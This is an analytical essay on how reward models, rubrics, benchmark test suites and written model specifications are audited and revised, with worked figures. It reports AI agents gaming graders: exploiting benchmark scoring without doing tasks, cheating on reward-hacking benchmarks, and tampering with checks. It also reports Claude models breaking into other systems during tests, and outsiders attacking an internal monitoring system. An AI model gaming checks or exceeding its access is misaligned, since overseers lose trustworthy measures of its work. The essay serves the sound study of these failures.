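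RM-Mistral gained 8.5 points on RewardHackBench, but 6.0 of them came from ordinary data alone. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs accounted for most of the gain. They made little difference to Skywork, which started with the highest scores. On JudgeBench, a test of general ability, each model's score changed by less than 2 points. The researchers did not train a policy against the repaired reward models, so a policy might still find a new bias to exploit.

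Researchers can test the discovery step separately by planting a fault. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained policies on rewards with hidden preferences, such as always favouring an answer by Google's Gemini over one by Anthropic's Claude. They showed a language model some of a policy's outputs with their scores and asked it to describe what the reward favoured, without telling it the true goal. They kept the description that helped an untrained model earn a higher reward. This tests whether a description is useful for predicting the reward, but an accurate description of a good reward would pass just as easily. Yan and Hewitt knew the preferences were faults because they had planted them.

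### Scoring every possible word

An explainer can find only preferences that show up in the pairs it reads. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this limit by restricting answers to a single token. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the reply, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. The researchers therefore did not have to guess which words to try.

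Two reward models from the same developer produced very different rankings. The one built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" first, and the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma model also ranked "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as your own, above "hope". It gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violent crimes, while the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. But both also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "blacks" in the Gemma model and "homosexuals" in the Llama model.

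These low scores do not prove prejudice. The name of any group is a strange answer to the question, and the Gemma-based model gave "pathologist" the same score as "blacks". Christian and colleagues therefore compared the reward models with people, using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Its 12,515 users made about 1.8 million choices among some 7,500 items. "Black people" came about 203rd on the website, while its average rank among the reward models was 6,591st.

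That comparison is better evidence, because people and reward models ranked the same list, but it is still imperfect. The website's visitors were not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they answered a slightly different question. On average, a reward model put about 65% of pairs in the same order as the visitors did, while two reward models agreed on about 78%. The visitors ranked "Universe" first and the reward models ranked it 320th on average, but few people would call that a serious fault.

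The low rank of "Black people" is worse than the low rank of "Universe" because a grader should not mark down an answer just for mentioning a group of people. This is a moral premise that most people would accept, and it does not come from the website's rankings. A policy trained on such scores might also avoid the words even where they belong. Christian and colleagues suspect that the scores are a side effect of training for harmlessness, because words for these groups appear disproportionately often in rejected answers. A critic could strengthen the case by comparing the scores of "homosexuals" and "heterosexuals" in otherwise identical answers.

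One-word answers are also unlike most of what a chatbot writes. The researchers used a guided search to find longer answers with very high scores, and many were ungrammatical and full of emoji. The search could not cover every possible answer, but it found some that any reader could recognise as bad.

### Love, freedom and the starting model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated why some reward models rank "love" above "freedom" and others do the reverse. They used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that experts had sorted into two groups. *Agency* words, such as "success" and "ability", concern individual goals, while *communion* words, such as "family" and "friends", concern relationships. When the question was about the best thing ever, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than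 those built on Gemma did, and communion words lower.

The starting models already differed in this way before anyone trained them to score answers. To show this, the researchers used the reward score implied by the log ratio of two models' probabilities, as in Direct Preference Optimization. A raw ratio exaggerates differences between words that neither model would ever use, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

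score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability of giving a word and q is Llama's. If Gemma gives a word 10% of the time and Llama 40%, the score is 0.25 × log 4, or 0.35. Suppose that another word has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama. Its raw log ratio is five times as large, but its weighted score is almost zero. Out of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol.

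In a further experiment, the same researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical human preferences with identical settings. The gap between them narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped closing. Reward models trained on about 100,000 or more comparisons differed much less, but those built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons.

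Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer to the question, so the criticism depends on the reward models' purpose, which was to learn the preferences behind people's choices. If two reward models learn from the same choices and still rank the words differently, at most one of them can match what those people would say. This applies Regnault's test to the starting model instead of the glass. The criticism would fail against a developer who chose Gemma because they wanted a reward model that favoured relationships, and who said so.

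### High marks for no work

Some verdicts need much less argument. If a grader gives full marks to an answer that does none of the work, the grader is wrong. A critic can say so without knowing what excellent work looks like, because everyone who understands the task can agree that the answer isn't excellent. Such an answer is a *minimal counterexample*.

In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported counterexamples of this kind for eight influential benchmarks that test AI agents. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes how the team built an agent to exploit the scoring systems instead of doing the tasks. Without solving a single task, the agent scored 100% on five benchmarks, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and about 73% on OSWorld. The team blames a general failure to isolate agents from the systems that grade them.

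The 73% is as good a counterexample as the 100%, since the correct score was zero. Finding these weaknesses took skill and effort, but recognising them as faults required only knowing that the benchmarks are meant to measure how many tasks an agent can do. The weaknesses don't show that any company's published score came from cheating, but a high score alone can't rule it out, and agents do sometimes cheat without being told to. Buntz notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found models from 2025 exploiting the grader in every attempt at certain tasks where they could see how the grader worked.

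Even an agent that does nothing can expose a fault in a grader. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) lists "pass by doing nothing" among the flaws in τ-bench, another test of AI agents. The critic has to state the premise carefully, because some tasks call for inaction. If a customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid, a good agent will leave the account unchanged, and so will an agent that does nothing. Only the good agent will have read the rules and explained the decision to the customer, so a grader that checks only the account misses most of the job.

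A learned reward model has no score that counts as full marks, so a critic has to compare scores instead. For the request about the mother's death, the critic could submit a blank reply, a copy of the request and an apology that contains no message, and check that each scores below the plain message to relatives. The judge that gave high scores to refusals to write an essay would have failed a similar test. But a reward model could easily pass this one and still score the cheerful list of grieving tips above the plain message. The list partly answers the request, so calling it the worse answer requires a judgement about what grieving relatives need.

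## Revising the standard while it is in use

As the engineer reads more answers, their view of what grieving relatives need may change. They might start out thinking that the message should be short, then read a short one that seems curt and decide that brevity matters less than they had thought. A score they called wrong in the morning could then look right by the afternoon. Critics need some freedom to revise their standard, because otherwise they can't correct for what they failed to foresee, but if they may change it at any moment, they are no better off than Wittgenstein's diary writer.

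### What people change while grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this kind of change *criteria drift*. They noticed it while watching people use EvalGen, a tool they built to help developers write automatic graders.

A developer gives EvalGen a prompt and a batch of the model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests yes-or-no criteria, such as a word limit, and the developer edits them. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python functions or as instructions for a model judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks some outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with those marks. It then reports how well the whole set of checks agrees with them:

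alignment = 2C(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F).

C is the share of bad outputs that fail at least one check, and F is the share of good outputs that do. In a trial on 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones and wrongly failed 39% of the good ones, which gives an alignment of 66%. An older tool that used no human input on criteria reached 54% with nine checks.

The formula treats the developer's marks as gold labels. To see how people arrive at such marks, the researchers gave nine practitioners who built products with language models up to 40 minutes each with EvalGen. The supplied task was to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets.

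Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across a new type of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had started with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun. After seeing how often the outputs broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of these two also said twice that they had given an output a thumbs down only to be consistent with earlier marks.

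The prompt told the model not to extract hashtags as entities. One participant took this to mean that a tweet containing "#Nike" should not produce "Nike" at all, while another accepted "Nike" as long as the # sign was removed. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for a # sign, so it matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. The first participant had worked out what they wanted only after grading several outputs.

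The hashtag participant clarified an ambiguous instruction. They can now fairly say that an output containing "Nike" is not what they want, though the model hadn't disobeyed a clear instruction. The change from "all" to "most" is more suspicious, because nothing had changed except how often the model failed. The prompt had asked for entities that appear in a reference work such as Wikipedia, and nothing in the outputs made a common noun a better answer to that request.

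Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before they judge outputs. Nine volunteers who spent less than an hour on a mostly unfamiliar task are weak evidence for such a general claim. Someone who had spent a year extracting names from tweets might have decided long ago how to treat hashtags. The researchers considered this and doubted that more time would stop the criteria from drifting, since participants were adapting them to the outputs and a model with new faults would presumably restart the drift. They compare graders to courts, which never finish refining their rules because new cases keep arriving. But they didn't measure whether the participants' later criteria were any better than their earlier ones.

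### Rubrics that change during training

Some developers deliberately revise rubrics while a policy is training, because a policy can learn to satisfy a fixed list of criteria without improving. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares the current policy's answers with those of a reference policy and derives new criteria from the differences. Training with this method improved results by up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics.

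In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used changing rubrics to train a small model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 read search results for each question and wrote criteria that stayed in force throughout. At every training step, GPT-4.1 also read several answers from the model being trained and proposed new criteria. Some rewarded useful information the model had just found. Others penalised bad behaviour, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look precise.

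A smaller model rated how fully each answer met each criterion. The answer's score was the total weight it earned, minus any penalties, divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a report meets three of four criteria, each with a weight of 1, and scores 75%. GPT-4.1 then detects the copying and adds a criterion that penalises it with a weight of −1. The same report now scores (3 − 1)/4, or 50%. If the policy stops copying, its score returns to 75%. Comparing the first score with the last would show no progress, although the last report is better.

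Shao and colleagues also dropped any added criterion on which all the answers to a question got the same mark and, of the rest, kept those whose marks varied most. This is sensible for training, because the algorithm compares answers to the same question, so a mark they all share makes no difference. But if every answer copies its sources, the criterion against copying is dropped too. A rubric pruned this way can rank the policy's answers against one another without penalising a fault they all have.

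The training score was therefore a poor measure of progress, so the researchers tested the policy on four outside benchmarks, whose rubrics people had written or checked. Its average score rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 after it, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's much more expensive research agent. Those figures are good evidence that the policy improved, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from revising the rubrics, because they cover the whole training stage.

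Other researchers also keep something constant while the rubric changes. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system with an "anchor" set of criteria that nobody may alter and an adaptive set that a language model revises. The model must list every change and keep the maximum total reward at or below 5, which limits how far a revision can stretch the scale. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes adapting a rubric to the policy's answers, then evaluating the policy with three stronger judges on separate questions. Such a panel is useful only if its judges don't share the training judge's weaknesses. GPT-4.1, for example, shared the weaknesses of the gold judge that rewarded refusals.

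*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports an experiment that tracked quality with a signal hidden from the training process. With an ordinary fixed rubric, reward hacking began late in training. As a remedy, the paper proposes scoring each training step on a random selection of the criteria, without rewriting any of them.

*RubricArmor* (2026) objects that rubrics revised in response to the policy always lag behind it, because they adapt only to behaviour the policy has already produced. It proposes simulating reward hacking before training begins and repairing the rubric then. This catches some faults earlier, but only those that the simulation produces.

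### Three reviews of a test suite

Rubrics are easy to revise because they are made of words. People have also revised graders made of code, such as those in the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, which measure how well AI agents write software. Each task in the original benchmark comes from a problem that was reported and later fixed in one of 12 public Python projects. An agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It succeeds if its code passes two sets of hidden tests, one to check that the problem is fixed and the other to check that nothing else has broken.

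These tests existed long before any agent attempted the tasks, and nobody adjusted them to suit the results. But the programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, not to accept every correct one.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first large review, in which OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on two faults: a report that left out something an agent would need, and tests that would reject valid fixes. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three rated either fault 2 or 3, or flagged another major problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of the remainder as SWE-bench Verified.

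The rule favoured removing tasks. If each reviewer independently rejected 10% of sound tasks by mistake, the three together would reject 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of them. OpenAI accepted this loss to be more confident about the tasks it kept. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Average success also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones.

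By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), which is at least 16% of the full benchmark that earlier reviewers had approved.

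One faulty task concerned a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The person who reported the problem wanted the diagrams to show type hints, notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the report. An agent could make the diagrams show the hints correctly but fail because it gave its function a different name. OpenAI called tests like this too narrow.

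The other main fault was that some tests checked for more than the task described. In the algebra library SymPy, a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p) left out the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The task describes only this bug, but the original programmer fixed two others in the same function at the same time, and the hidden tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

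In both examples the engineers compared the tests with the problem report. They needed to know only that a fix could do everything the report requested and still fail the tests, so they didn't have to know every correct fix. The 2024 reviewers had already used the same criterion. The audit added many failed attempts by a capable model and more reviewers for each task. A reviewer who has to imagine valid solutions may overlook the one that a test rejects, and that solution is easier to notice when a model has written it.

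Some models passed faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that a later version of the software might have added that parameter. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

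OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of these tasks as possibly broken. Researchers assisted by AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. The engineers had to form their own view from the task, the tests and the original fix before they could use the automated analysis. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

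| Review | Written beforehand | What reviewers appealed to | What the review added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Problem reports, tests, and a rubric for the reviewers | Whether the report was clear and the tests would accept a valid fix | Three developers' ratings of each task |
| February 2026 | The 500 approved tasks | Whether a fix that did what the report requested could fail | Results from 64 runs of a capable model, and evidence of memorised solutions |
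| July 2026 | Tasks, tests, original fixes, and a list of fault types | The same question, and whether an incomplete fix could pass | Agents that ran the code, and a count of lenient tests |

A model can sometimes pass a broken task. The engineers' count leaves 482 tasks that they did not judge broken. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks, so at least 105 of those must be tasks they judged broken. The model could have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, or the tests could have accepted an incomplete fix.

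The February audit could hardly have found tests that let bad fixes through, because it examined only tasks that a model often failed, and overly lenient tests let the model pass. In July OpenAI's reviewers also looked for this fault. The agent-assisted review identified it as the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%.

Correcting only one kind of fault can make a benchmark less accurate. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 80 have sound tests, 10 have tests that reject every fix and 10 have tests that accept anything. A model writes correct fixes for 60% of the tasks in each group. Its score is 48 + 0 + 10, or 58%, which is close to the true 60% because the errors nearly cancel. An auditor who studies only the failures repairs the strict tests, and the score becomes 48 + 6 + 10, or 64%. The score is now off by four points instead of two, even though every repair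 was justified.

### A written specification for graders

For tasks that no test suite can grade, a company can write down how it wants its models to behave and have a grader apply the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with its Model Spec. The evaluation has 596 prompts covering 225 provisions of the Spec. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the whole Spec, the conversation and a short rubric for the prompt. It scores each response five times from 1 to 7, and the response counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7.

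The researchers tested the rubrics on example responses that people had labelled as compliant or not. When a rubric's verdict differed from the label, they looked again to decide whether the mistake was in the rubric, the grader's interpretation of it, or the label.

GPT-4o complied with OpenAI's Spec 72% of the time, and the much newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe expected some increase simply because OpenAI had changed the Spec since it trained the older models. Some of GPT-4o's noncompliant answers may have broken rules that OpenAI had when it trained the model, and those were failures. Others may conflict only with rules that OpenAI wrote later, which makes GPT-4o unsuitable for OpenAI's present purposes but doesn't show that it failed at its original ones. Grading the same answers against both versions of the Spec would separate the two kinds.

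A written rule has no effect unless someone applies it, and OpenAI's rule against sycophancy did not stop the GPT-4o update. Graders who apply a rule may also disagree about what it means. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing what a user asks and giving sound business advice. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve costs.

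Zhang and colleagues gave three leading models the full Spec and had them judge whether OpenAI's models had complied with it. Any two of the judges agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.42, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 48% of the time. The researchers traced many of the disagreements to different readings of the Spec's principles and wording.

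They also found requests on which all five OpenAI models they tested failed. These made up 1.1% of a random sample of requests, but 5.1% of those on which the models' answers differed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer, and some of these cases did involve principles that contradicted each other. The researchers thus used models' answers to criticise the standard for judging those answers. They had chosen requests that force hard choices, so the Spec probably causes less trouble in everyday use.

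OpenAI expects to revise its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change, and that because the rules are published, any change has to be explicit. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a large revision on 29 October 2026. The revision organises the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's reason is that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

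The revision also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that style should suit each user, as judged from the user's comments and context. Some firmer defaults remain. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model should approach questions objectively and not take a side merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

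A grader that marked an answer down for its style under the previous version, from August, may have no reason to do so under the new one. The August verdict wasn't a mistake, but readers need its date to make sense of it. The new version also leaves more to the grader's interpretation, since two judges are more likely to disagree about whether an answer was faithful to what the user intended than about whether it uses bullet points.

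### The objection that revision excuses anything

OpenAI says it treats a conflict between a model's behaviour and the Spec as a serious bug, and fixes it by changing one or the other. A sceptic could reply that a company with that choice can never fail, because it can rewrite any rule its model breaks and find fault with any benchmark task its model gets wrong.

A company can unfairly raise a model's score without being dishonest if it looks for ambiguous test items only among the model's failures. Suppose it will release a model that passes at least 85% of a 100-item test, and the model passes 80 items. Thirty items are ambiguous enough to justify removing them, and they are spread evenly, with 24 among the passes and 6 among the failures. The company checks only the failures and removes those 6. Each removal is justified, but the score rises to 80 out of 94, or 85.1%, and the company releases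 the model. If it had checked every item, it would have removed all 30, and the score would have stayed at 80%, or 56 out of 70.

Having a choice of criteria creates a similar problem. Suppose a new policy is no better than the old one, but the company could defend any of ten criteria for comparing them. If each criterion has a 5% chance of favouring the new policy by luck, independently of the others, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. The company can then pick that criterion after seeing the results, and it can nearly always explain why that criterion was the important one.

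Medical researchers guard against this with *preregistration*, publicly recording a trial's main outcome and how they will analyse it before they collect the data. A developer could likewise record the prompts, criteria, grader and pass mark before training a policy. This is the strongest case for fixing a standard in advance. Preregistration would have prevented the 85.1% in the example, or at least made clear that the registered result was 80%.

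But registering criteria in advance fixes the bad ones in place as well as the good ones. Anyone who had registered SWE-bench's tests as the final standard would have to mark a working fix wrong because its author hadn't guessed the name `get_annotation`. The practitioners who used EvalGen would have registered a rule about hashtags before they had thought it through.

Preregistration allows revision. Researchers can report an analysis they thought of later, as long as they label it as such and also report the one they registered. A developer who revises a grader can likewise label the change and publish the scores from both versions. The developer can also register the procedure for revising the standard, as metrologists did when they limited how far each comparison could move the consensus value of the kilogram. Revision then becomes a form of epistemic iteration that outsiders can follow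 by comparing each version with the last.

### What the safeguards can catch

Dated versions let readers check for themselves what a company changed, instead of relying on its summary. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October version with the previous one. He found that sections on loving humanity and being curious had been removed, and objected to OpenAI's description of such cuts as removing style guidance. He also noticed that users can now override the rule about controlling side effects, and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, which leaves hard cases unclear.

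The record has to include the judge, its instructions, the rubrics and the test items, as well as the date of the Spec. Zhang and colleagues' three judges reached different verdicts from the same text, so a company could change its scores by replacing its grader with a newer model, without altering the Spec.

A stated reason for revising a standard is useful when it applies beyond the case that prompted it. "A test should not require a function name that the task never mentions" applies to every task, including those a company's model passed, and people can apply it without knowing the scores. "Most of these entities are proper nouns, which is good enough" is a reason only if someone can say what the output is good enough for. A company can nearly always find a plausible reason for a change it wants, so readers can judge the reason by whether the company also follows it where it lowers the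 score.

To run that test, the company has to regrade old answers. Suppose a developer relaxes the rule about proper nouns between two versions of a prompt:

| | Only proper nouns | Mostly proper nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's outputs | 70% | 92% |
| This month's outputs | 60% | 90% |

A developer who grades last month's outputs by the old rule and this month's by the new one might see the pass rate rise from 70% to 90%, even though the new version is worse under either rule. Regrading both sets of outputs by both rules would reveal this. The developer doesn't have to decide which rule is right, but does have to keep the old outputs. If the two rules rank the versions differently, regrading shows how much the result depends on the choice of rule, but someone still has to choose.

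Regrading is weaker evidence that the new rule is good. People often devise a rule to deal with particular answers, so it will produce sensible results on those answers, just as a length correction looks perfect on the audit set used to calculate it. To find out whether the rule works elsewhere, the developer has to stop revising it and apply it to cases that played no part in the revision. People who haven't seen the results can judge the same cases for comparison. An exception made for one awkward answer will usually do badly on this test or never apply.

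New cases can also show what a review missed. OpenAI's filter left 445 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks unflagged, and the engineers reviewed only the flagged ones. If they examined a random 100 of the unflagged tasks and found 5 broken, the best estimate would be about 22 broken tasks among the 445. Also, no model can have memorised the solutions to new programming tasks, which is one reason OpenAI has called for more benchmarks that experts write privately. But once the developer uses the results to revise the rule again, those cases are no longer fully independent, and the next test needs another set.

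None of these precautions would necessarily stop someone from loosening the standard openly and consistently. The developer could record when the standard changed to "mostly proper nouns", give a reason, regrade every old output and apply the new standard to a thousand new tweets, and it would be just as lenient on the new tweets as on the old. An objection to the looser standard has to start from what the list is for. If the names are going into a directory of companies, an entry for "shoes" is wrong however many other entries are right.

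## Evaluation by outsiders

A publisher who plans to print the names as a directory has good reason to object to the rule "mostly proper nouns", while the developer who chose it has little. The publisher also loses nothing if the developer's score falls, but may see only the finished list, not the grader that approved it.

### What each level of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access to an AI system. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only submit inputs and read the outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. *White-box* access covers everything inside the system, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). *Outside-the-box* access covers the surrounding material, such as code, training data and the results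 of internal tests. As far as was publicly known at the time, outside auditors of the leading systems had mostly had black-box access, which the paper argues is not enough for a rigorous audit.

A chatbot and its grader are separate systems, so an outsider with only black-box access to the chatbot has no access to the grader they want to criticise.

| What the outsider can examine | Faults this can reveal | What it can miss |
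|---|---|---|
| The finished policy | Bad habits in its answers | Where the habits came from, and grader faults the policy has not exploited |
| The grader's scores on request | Verdicts that change with order, high scores for empty answers | Rare errors, and how the developer used the scores |
| The grader's weights and training data | Strange answers with high scores, mistakes in the recorded choices | Effects of combining this grader with others |
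| The training run | Badly weighted signals, accidents in the code, habits that grow during training | Faults that nobody recognises as faults |

Anyone could count how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins, but only OpenAI could trace the habit to a reward signal. The answers alone were equally consistent with the habit coming from the pretraining text or the system prompt.

An outsider can learn more by comparing the finished policy with the model it started from. If training reached the best policy for its reward, the formula for that policy gives the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt:

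r(A) − r(B) = β · [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))].

Suppose training raised the probability of answer A from 10% to 40% and left answer B at 20%. The implied reward gap is β · log 4, or 1.39β, in A's favour. Someone who has never seen the grader can infer which answer it scored higher, but not by how many points unless they know β. The calculation assumes that training reached the best policy, which real training only approaches, and it recovers the combined effect of all the reward signals, not the effect of any single one. It also requires the exact model that training started from.

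An outsider who can request the grader's scores can test it by swapping the order of two answers, submitting a blank reply or scoring every possible one-word answer. Random checks give limited assurance about rare errors. If the outsider checks 3,000 randomly chosen answers and finds no fault, they can be 95% confident that faults affect fewer than about one in 1,000 answers from the same source, but training can turn a much rarer answer into the usual one.

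Access to the weights makes the search faster, because an auditor can calculate which small changes to an answer would raise its score most. Casper and colleagues note that this is harder with text than with images, since words can't change by tiny amounts, but researchers have found ways around the problem. Weights can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. Finding no examples of pandering is weak evidence that it doesn't, because the auditor may have asked the wrong questions. If nobody can tell from the model's internal activity whether a user has revealed themselves to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the answers don't depend on the user's politics. The same test would work on a reward model, though the auditor's tools may miss something, and Casper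 and colleagues acknowledge that such tools are imperfect.

Outsiders can examine the training data to find errors that every reward model trained on it has learned. They could take 200 of the contractors' recorded choices and ask people with time to check the facts whether they agree with those choices. Knowing who the contractors were also helps, since the ways in which they were unrepresentative suggest which biases to look for.

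Some faults appear only in the training run. An outsider who examined GPT-4o's reward signals one at a time might have approved them all, as OpenAI did, because the problem came from combining them. Google also penalised written reasoning by accident, through a fault in how a training run applied a penalty.

Even complete access doesn't guarantee an explanation. Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic then searched its own training for the reason one model tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task. It found examples of this biased reasoning in reinforcement learning records, but they didn't become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause.

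### Is black-box access enough?

The later paper *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, the weakest form, should be the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system being examined. It also lets auditors query a system repeatedly, works whatever is inside the system, and carries less risk than stronger access. This is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues argue. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more than the minimum.

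The two papers differ more over how far to trust the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box results as faithful to how a system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can change the system's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying flaw. A developer can also submit a different system. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that Meta's results for Llama 4 were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

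If a developer gave an auditor a different grader from the one used in training, the substitution would be harder to detect than it would be with a chatbot. Members of the public can compare the chatbot they use with the one an auditor describes, but they never see the grader used to train it. An auditor could ask the developer for a random sample of answers from the training run, with the scores recorded at the time, and rescore them with the supplied grader. If the scores don't match, the developer has supplied a different grader or a different version.

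### What outsiders can test today

Anyone can test a published reward model, so Christian and colleagues could examine ten without a company's cooperation. Anyone can also test public benchmarks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied past cases of AI agents cheating on benchmarks and identified eight recurring flaws. They turned these into a checklist for benchmark designers and built BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to look for ways to cheat a benchmark's grader. They argue that designers should make benchmarks secure from the start, because leading models exploit such flaws even without being trained on the benchmark.

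The graders that leading companies use in training are mostly private. The closest thing to an outside test of a grader has been the testing of monitoring systems, which check what AI agents do inside a company. METR's *Updates* describe how one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same with some of Anthropic's systems earlier in the year. These companies could let outsiders attack their reward models on similar terms.

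Most outside tests examine finished models. Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark, published in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. At the high end, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates of 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. The benchmark is one of 17 indicators in Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker. The company says it funds its public assessments itself and has the final say over their conclusions. It has also developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, whose models did poorly on the reward-hacking benchmark.

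If an agent has 100 such opportunities to cheat each day and cheats independently on each, a rate of 0.8% gives a 55% chance of at least one cheat a day, and a rate of 4.1% gives a 98% chance. Small differences between models are harder to interpret. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% could come from a single scenario.

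These rates are indirect evidence about graders. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn reward hacking in training, when they are rewarded for passing a check without doing the task. A rate of 62.8% is therefore a reason to suspect the graders used to train the model, but it doesn't show which one was flawed. Nor does a low rate show that the graders were sound, because the developer may have added separate training against cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) likewise tests finished models. It gives 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the function that evaluates the work. Some of the tasks form chains of different lengths, so researchers can study how models behave when the work takes longer.

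### An evaluator inside the company

METR has had much deeper access to Anthropic than Gray Swan needs for its tests. METR spent about 11 weeks in 2026 examining internal data and interviewing employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

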